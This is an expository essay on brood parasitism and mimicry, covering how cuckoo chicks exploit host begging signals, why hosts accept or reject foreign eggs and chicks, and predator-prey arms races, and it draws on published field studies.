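Taylor and colleagues then tested invertebrate predators and found that some, especially crab spiders and mantises, were worse at telling mimics from wasps. An insect hunted mainly by these animals would face less pressure to evolve a closer resemblance, even if every bird nearby could tell it from a wasp. The team concluded that the mix of predators in a place is a key factor in how accurate the mimics there are.

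These results distinguish two reasons a predator might avoid a mimic, though its behaviour looks the same in both cases. A mantis may leave a hoverfly alone because it cannot tell the fly from a wasp. A great tit can learn to tell them apart, but may not bother if the fly is a small meal and the wasp has a sting. If other food runs short or wasps become rare, the bird can start eating hoverflies at once, as predators may have done with the *Adelpha* mimics in Costa Rica. Mantises would have to risk eating wasps as well, or evolve better eyesight.

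The printing experiments are stronger evidence of what birds can do than of what they choose to do. The penalty for a wrong choice was much milder than a sting, so the birds had little reason to avoid doubtful insects. They also met the same few types repeatedly for weeks, whereas a wild bird meets many species, often in flight. Printed insects don't buzz or move either. The birds' lack of any preference at the start is another reason for caution, since Pfennig and Mullen cite experiments in which inexperienced birds avoided black and yellow stripes, and wild great tits have presumably met real wasps. Perhaps the birds did not at first take the printed wasps for real ones.

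A stronger test would give trained birds the same range of printed insects but punish them more harshly for choosing a wasp. If the birds then avoid the half-wasps they had learned to pick out, relaxed selection would explain why many poor mimics survive. If they keep eating them, less discerning predators such as spiders and mantises are a more likely explanation.

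## How do young cuckoos get other birds to feed them?

A young cuckoo needs the birds it deceives to feed it for weeks, whereas a harmless fly that looks like a wasp only needs predators to leave it alone. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how the common cuckoo does this. The female lays one egg in the nest of a small songbird, such as a reed warbler. The chick usually hatches first and, while still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and two more weeks after it leaves, by which time it may weigh six times as much as they do.

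Reed warblers will accept any chick in their nest, but they may not bring it enough food. A cuckoo chick needs as much as a whole brood of warblers, and the parents would normally bring a single chick much less.

### How parents decide what to bring

Parent birds cannot observe hunger directly, so they use begging as a proxy. A begging chick calls and opens its mouth wide to show the brightly coloured inside, called the *gape*. Nestlings generally beg harder as they get hungrier, and this can make their parents bring more food, although *Parental influence on begging call structure in zebra finches (Taeniopygia guttata)* notes that this effect has been inconsistent.

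Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, showed that reed warbler parents combine the gapes they see with the calls they hear when they adjust how often they bring food. Together, the two signals give them a more accurate measure of the brood's need than either does alone.

### Why a cuckoo has less reason for restraint

In an ordinary brood, selection can work against a chick that is too greedy, because full siblings share half their genes on average. A loss to a sibling therefore counts half as much as an equal loss to the chick itself. Suppose an extra insect would raise one chick's chance of survival by 2 percentage points and lower its siblings' chances by 5 points in total. The siblings' loss counts as 2.5, which is more than the gain, so selection favours leaving the insect to them. A parasite in the same nest is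 unrelated to the other chicks, so their loss counts as zero and selection favours taking the insect.

A common cuckoo has already got rid of its nestmates, but the same reasoning applies to the hosts' later broods. If the parents wear themselves out, a warbler chick loses future siblings, but a cuckoo loses no relatives.

There is some evidence that kinship affects how intensely chicks beg. Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) cite a comparison of bird species that found more intense begging in species whose nestmates were less closely related. Parasitic chicks also beg more intensely than their hosts' chicks, but Lichtenstein and Dearborn point out that the parasites may simply be hungrier.

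Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, tested in reed warbler nests whether a cuckoo calls so much because it needs more food than a host brood or because it is more selfish. They rejected the first explanation. Single cuckoos grew about as fast as four young warblers together, and more slowly than a blackbird chick, which is a similar size but not a parasite. The evidence for the second explanation was mixed, because cuckoos got more food than host broods relative to one measure of need but not another.

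Apart from kinship, a cuckoo differs from an ordinary chick in how much it gains by calling. Calls that make parents fetch more food help every chick in the nest. In a brood of four, a chick that calls harder uses its own energy but gets only about a quarter of the extra food, while a cuckoo gets all of it. This could explain why young warblers don't call like cuckoos even though their parents would respond.

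Predators may also discourage exaggerated begging. Dearborn (1998) studied brown-headed cowbirds, American parasites that grow up alongside their hosts' chicks, in indigo bunting nests. His results suggested that bunting chicks in nests without a cowbird could get more food by begging harder, and he mentions the danger of attracting predators as a possible reason they don't. Parasites face that danger too, so it cannot by itself explain why they beg more than other chicks.

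A cuckoo also has a practical reason to limit its demands, since it depends on its hosts for about five weeks. Reed warblers can work harder for a short time if researchers add chicks to their brood, but they bring a lone cuckoo only about as much food as they bring an average brood. Davies suggests that a cuckoo may not benefit from demanding food faster than its hosts can keep supplying it.

### One chick that sounds like a brood

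In 1998 Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble published experiments on how a cuckoo chick gets as much food as a whole brood. They first tested whether its size was enough. When they replaced a reed warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a cuckoo chick, the warblers fed it much less than they would a cuckoo, and about as much as a single chick of their own.

The cuckoo's calls were more unusual than its size. To a human ear, they sound like a nest full of young warblers because of how fast the cuckoo calls.

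| Chicks begging | Calls per second |
|---|---|
| One reed warbler | About 0.3 |
| One blackbird or song thrush | About 1 |
| A brood of reed warblers | Up to about 3.6 |
| One cuckoo | About 5.6 |

The researchers then put loudspeakers beside warbler nests that held a single blackbird or thrush chick. When the speakers played cuckoo calls, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would a cuckoo. Recordings of a warbler brood had the same effect.

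To test whether any extra begging noise would make the parents work harder, the researchers played recordings at nests with ordinary warbler broods. The calls of a cuckoo or of a whole brood increased feeding, but the calls of one extra warbler chick made no difference.

These playbacks show that the calls increase feeding, but not why a cuckoo calls faster than an entire brood. Kilner, Noble and Davies argued in 1999 that the cuckoo has to make up for having only one mouth. Suppose parents average the number of mouths they see and the number of chicks they seem to hear. Four warblers that look and sound like four chicks score 4. A cuckoo that looks like one chick and sounds like four scores only 2.5, and it would have to sound like seven to score 4. Real warblers may weigh the two signals differently, but as long as they use both, a chick that exactly copied the sound of a brood would get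 too little food.

The cuckoo's begging is partly accurate. Kilner and Davies found that it varied with the chick's hunger, so the hosts can still use it to judge when the chick needs food. But it misleads them about how much food is worth bringing to the nest, so they respond as if they had several young of their own.

### False mouths and red mouths

The Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chick also removes its hosts' young, but it makes up for having only one mouth with a visual signal instead. It has a patch of bare yellow skin on each wing. *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda, 2005) describes the patches as very similar in colour to the chick's gape. *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005) reports that the chick displays a patch to its hosts as they arrive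 with food, so that the hosts seem to see more than one open mouth.

When the researchers painted the patches black, the chicks received less food. According to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*, the patches do not look much like open mouths, but the hosts apparently cannot tell the difference in a dark nest. The experiment is good evidence that the patches increase feeding, but it does not prove that hosts mistake them for mouths, because hosts would behave the same way if they brought more food whenever they saw more yellow.

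The common cuckoo's mouth is bright red, and biologists long supposed that hosts found it irresistible. They call a signal a *supernormal stimulus* if it is more extreme than the natural one and gets a stronger response. Noble, Davies and colleagues tested this idea in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)* (1999) by reddening the mouths of some host nestlings. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave the reddened nestlings no more food than the others.

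That result counts against the idea but may not settle it. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) objected in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* that earlier experiments had not considered how birds see. A mouth that looks convincingly red to a person may not look like a cuckoo's to a warbler.

### Chicks that change their calls

A parasite that uses several hosts has a further problem, because different hosts' chicks may beg differently. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, mostly uses the superb fairy-wren but sometimes the buff-rumped thornbill. Its chicks accurately match the begging calls of either host's young, even though they throw those young out of the nest soon after hatching and so have none to copy.

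For *Socially Acquired Host-Specific Mimicry and the Evolution of Host Races* (2008), Langmore, Maurer and colleagues moved cuckoo eggs from fairy-wren nests to thornbill nests to find out how cuckoo chicks come to mimic the calls of their hosts' young. All the chicks began with the fairy-wren call. In thornbill nests, their calls became more variable and then quickly came to resemble those of young thornbills. The researchers concluded that the foster parents shape the calls, because the chick tries variations and keeps those that bring food.

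Other birds can learn this way. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* (ten Cate, 2021) describes experiments in which researchers fed budgerigars whenever their calls came closer to a target sound. The birds changed their calls towards the target without ever hearing it. A bronze-cuckoo likewise needs no information about thornbill chicks, because its foster parents' responses are enough to guide it.

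Common cuckoos are less exact mimics. They form strains that specialise in different hosts, and Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared the calls of four such strains with those of their hosts' chicks. The structure of the notes differed between the chicks of different hosts but not between the cuckoo strains. Joah Madden and Davies later found that cuckoo strains do beg differently, and that this difference develops through experience and makes the hosts bring more food. So common cuckoos may adjust to their hosts too, but without copying the chicks' notes.

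Some parasites can't adjust to whichever host raises them. Young Levaillant's cuckoos in West Africa sound like the fledglings of their main host, the brown babbler, but those raised by other hosts show little or no such resemblance, according to *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa*. The recordings were uneven across hosts, so a weaker resemblance could have gone unnoticed.

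### Food from strangers

Young great spotted cuckoos in Spain can get food even from birds that did not raise them. Their main host is the magpie, and after leaving the nest they often gather in groups that several magpies feed. Soler, Pérez-Contreras and colleagues (2014), in *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults*, investigated which magpies do this and why.

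Researchers caught 15 great spotted cuckoo fledglings, fitted them with radio transmitters and moved eight of them an average of 7 kilometres away. After two weeks, only one bird in each group had died. Nobody has seen great spotted cuckoos of this age feed themselves, so magpies that had never met the displaced birds almost certainly fed them.

The researchers then followed tagged fledglings for about 350 hours and recorded 374 feedings. Magpies other than the foster parents provided 43% of them. All of these helpers with a known history had raised only cuckoos that year, but they came from just five territories. The team watched few magpies that had raised both species, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

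An experiment with a stuffed cuckoo gives stronger evidence that a magpie's response to a begging cuckoo depends on the magpie's circumstances. The researchers placed the stuffed cuckoo near magpies in 56 territories and played recordings of begging. Magpies with cuckoo fledglings brought food in 23% of trials and were aggressive in 19%. Magpies with their own fledglings never brought food and were aggressive in 70% of trials.

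Soler and colleagues think the cuckoo's begging is not a supernormal stimulus, because a supernormal stimulus should have worked on both groups of magpies. In early trials, no magpie approached the stuffed bird when it was silent, so the calls do matter. But they seem to work mainly on magpies that are already feeding cuckoos and have no young of their own for comparison. The researchers suggest that young cuckoos may sound so alike that these magpies cannot tell them apart, but had not yet measured how much the calls vary.

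### When cuckoo calls reduce feeding

Exaggerated calls can even reduce parental care in a host that cuckoos seldom use. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, expected common cuckoo calls to make barn swallows work harder. Cuckoos in their study area in north-eastern China mainly use the Oriental reed warbler, and had laid in 62 of 373 warbler nests. An earlier search of 349 swallow nests there had found no cuckoos, although one turned up in a nearby village each year from 2021 to 2024.

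The researchers tested 93 swallow nests over three seasons, fixing a speaker within 30 centimetres of each. They counted the parents' visits during an hour of silence and during an hour of each recording. One recording was of swallow chicks and another of cuckoos from warbler nests. In the last season they added a recording of a cuckoo that swallows had raised.

Male swallows fed their chicks less often during both cuckoo recordings than during silence or the swallow recording. Females fed less often only when they heard the cuckoos from warbler nests. Tian and colleagues concluded that the cuckoo's begging is suited to its usual hosts and doesn't make all birds bring food.

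Several details make the result less clear. The silent hour always came first, so if parents gradually slowed down, every recording would have seemed to reduce feeding. The researchers allowed for the order in their analysis, and the comparison with swallow calls largely avoids the problem. The cuckoo recordings were also 3.5 to 6 decibels quieter than the swallow recording, which might make them less effective but doesn't explain why they would reduce feeding below the level in silence. The recording of the cuckoo from a swallow nest came from one bird, which was about a week older than the other chicks.

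More seriously, the swallow recording didn't reliably increase feeding either. It made no significant difference to females, and its effect on males was significant only when the researchers combined the data from all three years. Playing any recording through a loudspeaker may therefore be a poor way to get these swallows to bring more food.

The swallows also still had their own chicks in the nest, so they may have reacted to an unfamiliar call beside their brood. A real cuckoo would be the only chick there. Cuckoos sometimes survive to leave swallow nests, so their calls cannot always deter the parents.

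### Imitation or exaggeration?

A parasite's calls might work because they resemble those of the host's own young, or because they exaggerate a signal the host already responds to. *Coevolution of acoustical communication between obligate avian brood parasites and their hosts* counts 31 parasitic species in which biologists have reported imitation of host begging calls, and only six with supernormal, or exaggerated, begging. But recording two similar calls is easier than showing how hosts respond to an exaggerated one, so the difference may partly reflect what biologists have studied.

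Blair (2024) explains in *Begging Call Mimicry and Host Manipulation by Brood-Parasitic Honeyguides* that a resemblance counts as mimicry only if it is in features the host perceives, the host responds to the copy as it does to the original, and the parasite benefits. Biologists also have to rule out chance and shared ancestry. The case for mimicry is stronger if the parasite sounds more like its host than like its own closest relatives.

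Claims that parasitic chicks exaggerate their begging also need to be checked against non-parasitic relatives. Cowbird chicks beg intensely, but they may have inherited this behaviour from ancestors that raised their own young, rather than evolved it to exploit hosts. When Rivers et al. (2014) put young red-winged blackbirds, which are close relatives but not parasites, in the nests of one of the cowbird's hosts, the blackbirds begged at least as intensely as cowbirds do.

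If imitation matters, a cuckoo chick's call should work best when it closely matches the calls of the host's brood, and it should fail on birds whose chicks sound different. If exaggeration matters, hosts should keep bringing more food as the call goes beyond anything their brood produces, and birds that have never met the parasite should respond too.

By these standards, the common cuckoo seems to rely more on exaggeration. It calls faster than a brood, and its notes do not vary to match different hosts. Its calls also work on red-winged blackbirds in North America, far from its usual hosts. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which these blackbirds brought more food when they heard common cuckoos than when they heard cowbirds, which do parasitise them. The main evidence against this is the swallows' response, which suggests that the calls need at least some resemblance to what a host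 expects.

The bronze-cuckoo provides better evidence of imitation. If its foster parents shape its calls by feeding it, the calls could have changed in any way that brought more food. In thornbill nests they came to resemble the calls of young thornbills, so thornbill parents probably feed a chick more when it sounds like their own young.

Researchers could separate the two explanations in reed warblers by playing a thrush chick's notes at the cuckoo's rate of 5.6 per second. If the warblers then feed a lone chick as much as a brood, the rate is enough and the notes need not sound like a warbler's. Playing warbler notes at increasing rates would show whether feeding levels off at the rate of a normal brood or continues to rise.

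Neither explanation yet accounts for the greater and lesser honeyguides, two African parasites that kill their hosts' chicks. A single honeyguide chick gets as much food as a whole host brood, and biologists had suggested that it sounds like several chicks. Blair found that it imitates a single host chick. He then looked for some other exaggerated quality in its calls, such as a rougher sound, but found no statistically significant differences from host chicks. In Zambia he also played calls with the honeyguide's pattern of rising and falling loudness to barbets, the lesser honeyguide's hosts, but this did not appear to make them bring more food. It remains unclear how a honeyguide chick gets so much.

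## Why do many hosts raise a foreign chick they could reject?

Reed warblers often throw a cuckoo's egg out of their nest, but if they miss it, they feed the chick until it is several times their own size. This is odd because the chick should be easier to recognise than the egg. A cuckoo's egg can look very like its host's, while a common cuckoo chick looks nothing like a young warbler. According to *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, common cuckoo hosts that face the best copies reject 60 to 100% of foreign eggs, compared with 0 to 40% for hosts that face poorer copies.

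Hosts recognise foreign eggs in two ways (Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore, 2014, in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution*). A bird can compare each egg with a *template*, an internal image of its own eggs, or it can look for the egg that differs from the rest. Great reed warblers and tawny-flanked prinias do both. But a cuckoo chick that has pushed everything else out of the nest leaves the parents nothing to compare it with. To recognise it, they would need a template for chicks, which is hard to acquire safely.

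### Learning from the wrong chick

In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem argued that hosts of the common cuckoo do better if they never learn what their chicks look like. A parent that imprinted on its first brood would permanently learn the appearance of those chicks and reject any later ones that looked different. This would work if the first brood were its own. But if a cuckoo hatched in that first nest, it would be the only chick left to learn from, and the parent would accept cuckoos and reject its own young for the rest of its life.

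Learning to recognize eggs does not carry this risk, because the cuckoo's egg lies among the host's own. At worst, the parent learns to treat both kinds as its own and keeps accepting cuckoo eggs, as it would have without learning.

Suppose that 20% of nests contain a cuckoo, that a parent has three more broods after its first, and that rejecting a cuckoo chick saves it half a brood because it can nest again. A parent that accepts every chick raises an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 later broods. Learning the right template adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.3 broods, while learning the wrong one loses all 2.4. Since 80% of parents learn correctly and 20% do not, the average effect of learning is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 2.4, a loss of 0.24 broods.

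In general, if q is the share of nests with a cuckoo, n the number of later broods and s the fraction of a brood that rejecting a cuckoo saves, learning loses n × q × (1 − q) × (1 − s) broods. The loss grows with the number of later broods, and with the share of nests with a cuckoo until that share reaches half. Even if rejecting a cuckoo saved a whole brood, the loss would only fall to zero.

That result depends on the mistake being permanent. The table also shows a parent that gives up its wrong template after losing one brood to it, and then accepts every chick. The last column is for a parent that learns to recognize its own eggs, on the assumption that rejecting a cuckoo egg saves 90% of a brood.

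| Nests with a cuckoo | Later broods | Learns chicks, never corrects a mistake | Learns chicks, corrects after one lost brood | Learns eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | −0.16 | −0.03 | +0.29 |
| 20% | 3 | −0.24 | +0.04 | +0.43 |
| 50% | 3 | −0.38 | −0.06 | +0.68 |
| 50% | 4 | −0.50 | +0.03 | +0.90 |

If parents can correct their mistakes, whether they benefit from learning depends on how many later broods they have and what share of nests contain cuckoos. A long-lived bird with few cuckoos around could still benefit even if it learned wrongly once.

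Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, doubts that the argument applies to real hosts. He points out that first-year breeders of many species already reject foreign eggs, and that studies have typically found no effect of a female's age. However, *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* reports that older birds discriminate better than first-time breeders. Grim's main point holds either way. Lotem's argument counts only against learning a template from the first brood, because a bird born with a template cannot learn the wrong one.

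The argument also suggests that chick rejection should be common where parasites grow up beside the host's young, because a parent that imprinted on a mixed brood would accept both kinds and lose nothing by it. *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts* models this case and finds that learning can benefit hosts, but notes that hosts of such parasites generally do not reject the chicks. The clearest cases of rejection have come from hosts whose cuckoos are alone in the nest, where learning from the first brood should be most dangerous.

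### Hosts that do reject chicks

The superb fairy-wren, a small Australian songbird, is the best-known example. In 2003, Langmore, Hunt and Kilner reported in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* that fairy-wrens never deserted their own broods. They abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and every nest with a lone shining bronze-cuckoo chick.

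The main cue was that the chick was alone. A parent can use this cue without knowing what any chick looks like, so it avoids Lotem's problem. But the wrens treated the two kinds of cuckoo differently even though both were alone, so the wrens must also use something else. Later work found that they also respond to the chick's appearance and calls, and to signs that cuckoos are in the area.

Even reed warblers, which will feed almost any chick, sometimes desert one that takes unusually long to leave the nest. A cuckoo chick takes longer than a warbler brood, so this rule also lets hosts reject it without a template of their own young.

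Gerygones, small warblers of Australia and nearby islands, do use a template. They pick up the living cuckoo chick and throw it out, sometimes within hours of hatching and before it can remove their own young. Noh, Gloag and Langmore (2018), in *True recognition of nestlings by hosts selects for mimetic cuckoo chicks*, found that large-billed gerygones judge a hatchling partly by how many down feathers it has. They inferred that the template is largely inborn, since learning it from a first brood would be risky. Gerygones' responses also depend on whether they have seen an adult cuckoo at the nest during laying, which fits the acceptance rule that the threshold should be stricter when fakes are more likely.

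Chick rejection may be more widespread than records show. Grim notes that few researchers had followed foreign chicks until they left the nest, and that parents may feed a chick less instead of abandoning it.

### A password learned in the egg

Fairy-wrens may avoid the problem in another way, with the chick doing the learning. In *Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens reveals intruder cuckoo nestlings*, Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2012) found that females call to their eggs. After hatching, the chicks beg with a call containing a key element of their mother's call.

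To find out whether chicks inherit this element or learn it, the researchers swapped eggs between nests. The chicks' begging calls resembled their foster mother's call more than their genetic mother's, so they had apparently learned it while still in the egg. The calls of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks matched least well. In playback tests, adults responded more to the calls of chicks hatched in their own nest than to those of other wrens or cuckoos.

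A mother that checks for this password compares the chick's call with her own, which a cuckoo in her first brood cannot change. Timing may explain why the cuckoo fails to learn the password. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Forging a New Link*, females start calling around the tenth day of incubation, which gives their own embryos about five days to learn but the cuckoo only about two. A cuckoo that laid earlier or learned faster might defeat this check.

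These cuckoos are good mimics of fairy-wren begging in general, but the password differs from nest to nest. The playback tests only measured how adults respond to calls, not whether they desert a real cuckoo that gets the password wrong. National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* reports that cuckoos were also rare at the site, so researchers had little chance to observe the defence.

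Kleindorfer, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) have since found similar calling in all eight species of the fairy-wren family that they studied. In *Nestling Begging Calls Resemble Maternal Vocal Signatures When Mothers Call Slowly*, they analysed 624 calls from 125 females. The heart rates of superb fairy-wren embryos changed more when they heard the element that chicks later copy than when they heard another part of the call. Across the eight species, chicks' calls matched their mothers' calls better when the mothers called more slowly. Some of that match could be inherited in nests where nobody has moved the eggs.

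The calls may not have evolved as a defence against cuckoos. Red-backed fairy-wren parents bring more food to chicks that copy the call accurately, which could favour learning the call even where cuckoos never lay eggs.

### Cuckoos that look like their hosts' chicks

If parents reject chicks that look wrong, selection should favour cuckoo chicks that look like the hosts' own. Bronze-cuckoos appear to have evolved this way. Langmore, Stevens and colleagues (2011), in *Visual mimicry of host nestlings by cuckoos*, modelled how hosts see chicks and found that the young of three bronze-cuckoo species closely resemble those of their hosts. Each cuckoo matched its own hosts better than it matched other hosts, which suggests that the resemblance is not a coincidence. How closely a cuckoo matched its hosts depended on how varied those hosts were.

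This could also explain why fairy-wrens abandoned only 40% of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks but all shining bronze-cuckoo chicks. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo specialises in fairy-wrens, while the shining bronze-cuckoo parasitises them only occasionally.

Parasite and host chicks can look alike for reasons other than hosts rejecting bad copies. The chicks of indigobirds, a group of African parasitic finches, copy the looks, sounds and movements of their hosts' chicks very accurately, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cheating birds mimic host nestlings to deceive foster parents*. Parasite and host chicks both have elaborate mouth markings. One proposal is that the parasites evolved exaggerated markings first, because these got them more food, and that the hosts' own chicks then evolved to copy them.

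Copying a host's chick may split one cuckoo species into two. When some cuckoos adopt a new host, their chicks have to match different young, and a chick that falls between the two types will satisfy neither host. In 2024, Langmore, Grealy and colleagues reported evidence for this process in *Coevolution with hosts underpins speciation*. They combined two decades of fieldwork on bronze-cuckoos with DNA from museum specimens, including eggshells. They found that where a cuckoo species uses several hosts, populations that prefer different hosts have diverged in genes and appearance, even when they live in the same area.

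The team also compared whole lineages of cuckoos. Those that harm their hosts most had formed new species faster than less harmful or non-parasitic relatives, and were more likely to have done so without geographical separation. Lineages differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence of a cause than the divergence between bronze-cuckoos on different hosts. Together, though, the two results provide evidence of speciation caused by such contests, which Feeney and colleagues had described as lacking ten years earlier.

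### Signatures on eggs

Hosts can also evolve eggs that are harder to copy. In some species, each female's eggs have their own colour and markings, which biologists call an *egg signature*, so a good copy of one female's eggs may not match another's. Suppose eggs varied independently in three traits, each with four equally common forms that the host can tell apart. An egg that copied one combination would match only one nest in 64.

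Much of the evidence comes from the cuckoo finch and its hosts in Zambia. In *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011) tested three hosts by placing foreign eggs in their nests. The host with the most variable eggs was the worst at telling eggs apart, and the host with the least variable eggs was among the more discriminating. A bird whose eggs are distinctive enough may not need sharp eyesight, because most foreign eggs will look obviously wrong. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (Caves, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a female can make a foreign egg stand out. She can lay eggs unlike other females' or make her own more alike, and here too hosts tend to have evolved one more than the other.

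Tawny-flanked prinias have the most variable eggs of the cuckoo finch's current hosts. In 157 experiments, Dixit and colleagues found that prinias were more likely to reject an egg if its colour differed from their own or if its markings covered more or less of the shell. By one standard statistic, the measured traits accounted for only about a third of the variation in the birds' decisions, so prinias probably use other features too.

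How easily a host can spot a foreign egg depends partly on how complex the eggs' patterns are. *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* reports 126 experiments in which researchers swapped one prinia egg for another that they judged to be a good match. Weber's law says that animals notice relative differences more than absolute ones. A small difference between two simple eggs is therefore easier to see than the same difference between two complex eggs.

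The parasite's eggs have changed too. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* compares eggs from 414 prinia clutches and 162 cuckoo finch clutches, dating from 1970 to 2020. The cuckoo finch's eggs evolved rapidly, but the prinias' eggs evolved away from them, so the mimicry stayed imperfect.

Signatures can work even against an excellent copy. The African cuckoo lays nearly perfect copies of fork-tailed drongo eggs, but eggs differ so much between individual drongos that a typical cuckoo egg still looks wrong in a typical nest. *When perfection isn't enough* (Lund, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) concludes that this variation is an effective defence.

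### Too little time, costly mistakes or a good enough defence?

Biologists have three main explanations for why hosts accept foreign young. Hosts may not have had time to evolve a defence, rejection may lead to mistakes that do too much harm, or an earlier defence may already remove most of the danger.

Lack of time is most plausible as an explanation for some hosts of the brown-headed cowbird. Many cowbird hosts reject fewer than 30% of its eggs, although the eggs look nothing like their own, and some may have met the cowbird only recently as people changed the landscape. The explanation is much less plausible for hosts of the greater honeyguide, since some of its races have used their hosts for about three million years. Hosts can also respond quickly. Azure-winged magpies were rejecting foreign eggs less than 20 years after common cuckoos began laying in their nests. That is probably too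 fast for genetic change, so the magpies may have learned to reject the eggs.

The risk of mistakes can explain why hosts still accept parasites after a very long evolutionary contest. Lotem's argument concerns one especially bad mistake, but a host can also break its own egg while removing a foreign one, or abandon a healthy brood. Some parasites make rejection riskier by destroying the nests of hosts that remove their eggs. Cowbirds also often leave some of the host's own chicks alive, so a host that accepts one loses less than a reed warbler that accepts a cuckoo. Low rejection by cowbird hosts therefore does not by itself show that they need more time to evolve defenses.

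Grim favours the third explanation for hosts that are good at rejecting eggs. Suppose cuckoos lay in 200 of 1,000 nests, and a rule for rejecting chicks also makes parents abandon 5% of their own broods. If the hosts accept every egg, the rule helps them, because it removes 200 cuckoos and loses 40 host broods. If they already reject 90% of cuckoo eggs, the rule harms them, because it removes only 20 cuckoos and loses 49 host broods.

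*Evolution in a host-parasite system* (Britton, 2009) uses the term *strategy-blocking* for cases where one defence makes another unnecessary, and shows that either egg rejection or chick rejection can block the other. In the model, reed warblers evolve egg rejection, which leaves too few cuckoo chicks for chick rejection to be worthwhile. Fairy-wrens evolve chick rejection instead, which makes egg rejection unnecessary. They do so because they have a longer breeding season and their eggs hatch sooner, which gives them a much better chance of raising another brood after deserting a cuckoo.

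The known cases mostly fit. Fairy-wrens reject only about 11% of badly matched model eggs, according to *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour*. Gerygones accept real cuckoo eggs, which are dark and hard to see inside their domed nests. Both hosts therefore meet many cuckoo chicks. But having one defence does not completely prevent a host from having another. Reed warblers reject eggs and sometimes desert chicks that stay in the nest too long, and in Britton's model hosts can have both defences if they breed fast enough in a rich environment.

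Reed warblers already remove many cuckoos by rejecting eggs, and learning to recognise the remaining chicks could do more harm than good if the birds made mistakes. These two factors explain more than a lack of time to evolve chick rejection does. For fairy-wrens, mimicry by Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo is the most likely reason that many of its chicks survive, since the same birds abandon every shining bronze-cuckoo chick.

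The behaviour of dunnocks, another common cuckoo host, is harder to explain. They accept cuckoo eggs that look quite unlike their own, so they have no egg defence that would make rejecting chicks unnecessary. Lotem's argument could explain why they don't learn to recognise chicks, but not why they don't learn to recognise eggs. Dunnocks may not have had enough time to evolve a defence, or cuckoos may parasitise them too rarely for one to do more good than harm.

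## What happens to a signal after outsiders begin to exploit it?

Some exploited signals carry on almost unchanged, some become more varied, and one cricket population in Hawaii has lost its song. Prinia eggs have changed within fifty years under pressure from the cuckoo finch, while dunnocks still accept cuckoo eggs that look nothing like their own. The outcome depends partly on whether the exploiter or the exploited species is under stronger selection to change.

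### Who falls behind in an arms race?

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described how an adaptation in one species can change the selection on another, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this continues back and forth, it may become a runaway escalation, or *arms race*. They listed several possible outcomes. One species may drive the other extinct, or reach its own optimum and so prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle where neither can gain by a small change, as Dawkins and Krebs thought flowers and bees had done. Or the race may cycle without reaching a stable end.

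The species under stronger selection should get ahead. By the life–dinner principle, that is the prey, since a rabbit that loses the chase dies, while the fox only misses a meal if the rabbit escapes.

In 1982 Dawkins described the *rare-enemy effect*, which works in the opposite direction. If there are hundreds of rabbits for every fox, most rabbits seldom meet one and gain little from being faster. Every fox still has to catch rabbits, so the rabbits should lag behind the foxes in adaptation.

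Biologists had noticed the conflict between these ideas, but *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) was apparently the first paper to put both into one mathematical model. In its first model, an animal's fitness is proportional to how long it lives. Prey die from predation or from other causes. Predators die from killing too few prey, a risk that rises steeply as their kills decrease, or from other causes. The strength of selection is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in how often attacks succeed.

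Under their formulas, selection is stronger on the prey if predation causes a larger share of prey deaths than starvation causes of predator deaths. Suppose each predator kills five prey a year, both species die of other causes at a rate of 1 per year, and starvation adds 0.2 to the predator's rate. Starvation then causes a sixth of predator deaths. With ten prey per predator, predation causes a third of prey deaths, so selection is stronger on the prey. With 25 prey per predator, the two shares are equal, and with 100, predation causes only about 5% of prey deaths, so selection is stronger on the predator.

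The life–dinner principle holds only if other things are roughly equal, and they seldom are, because predators are usually much rarer than their prey. McLean and colleagues cite food-web studies in which traits for finding food typically evolve faster than traits for avoiding being eaten.

Their second model gives predators and prey running speeds that can evolve, and the faster animal wins each encounter. Selection on speed is strongest when the two are evenly matched. If predators already catch nearly everything, a slightly faster prey animal still gets caught, so selection weakens even on the species that is behind. In many cases both species keep getting faster at the same pace and the share of attacks that succeed stays constant, so a steady success rate doesn't prove that the race has stopped. When prey greatly outnumber predators, almost every attack can succeed. The model doesn't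 produce the opposite outcome, where almost every attack fails, because predators that nearly always fail come under strong selection to improve.

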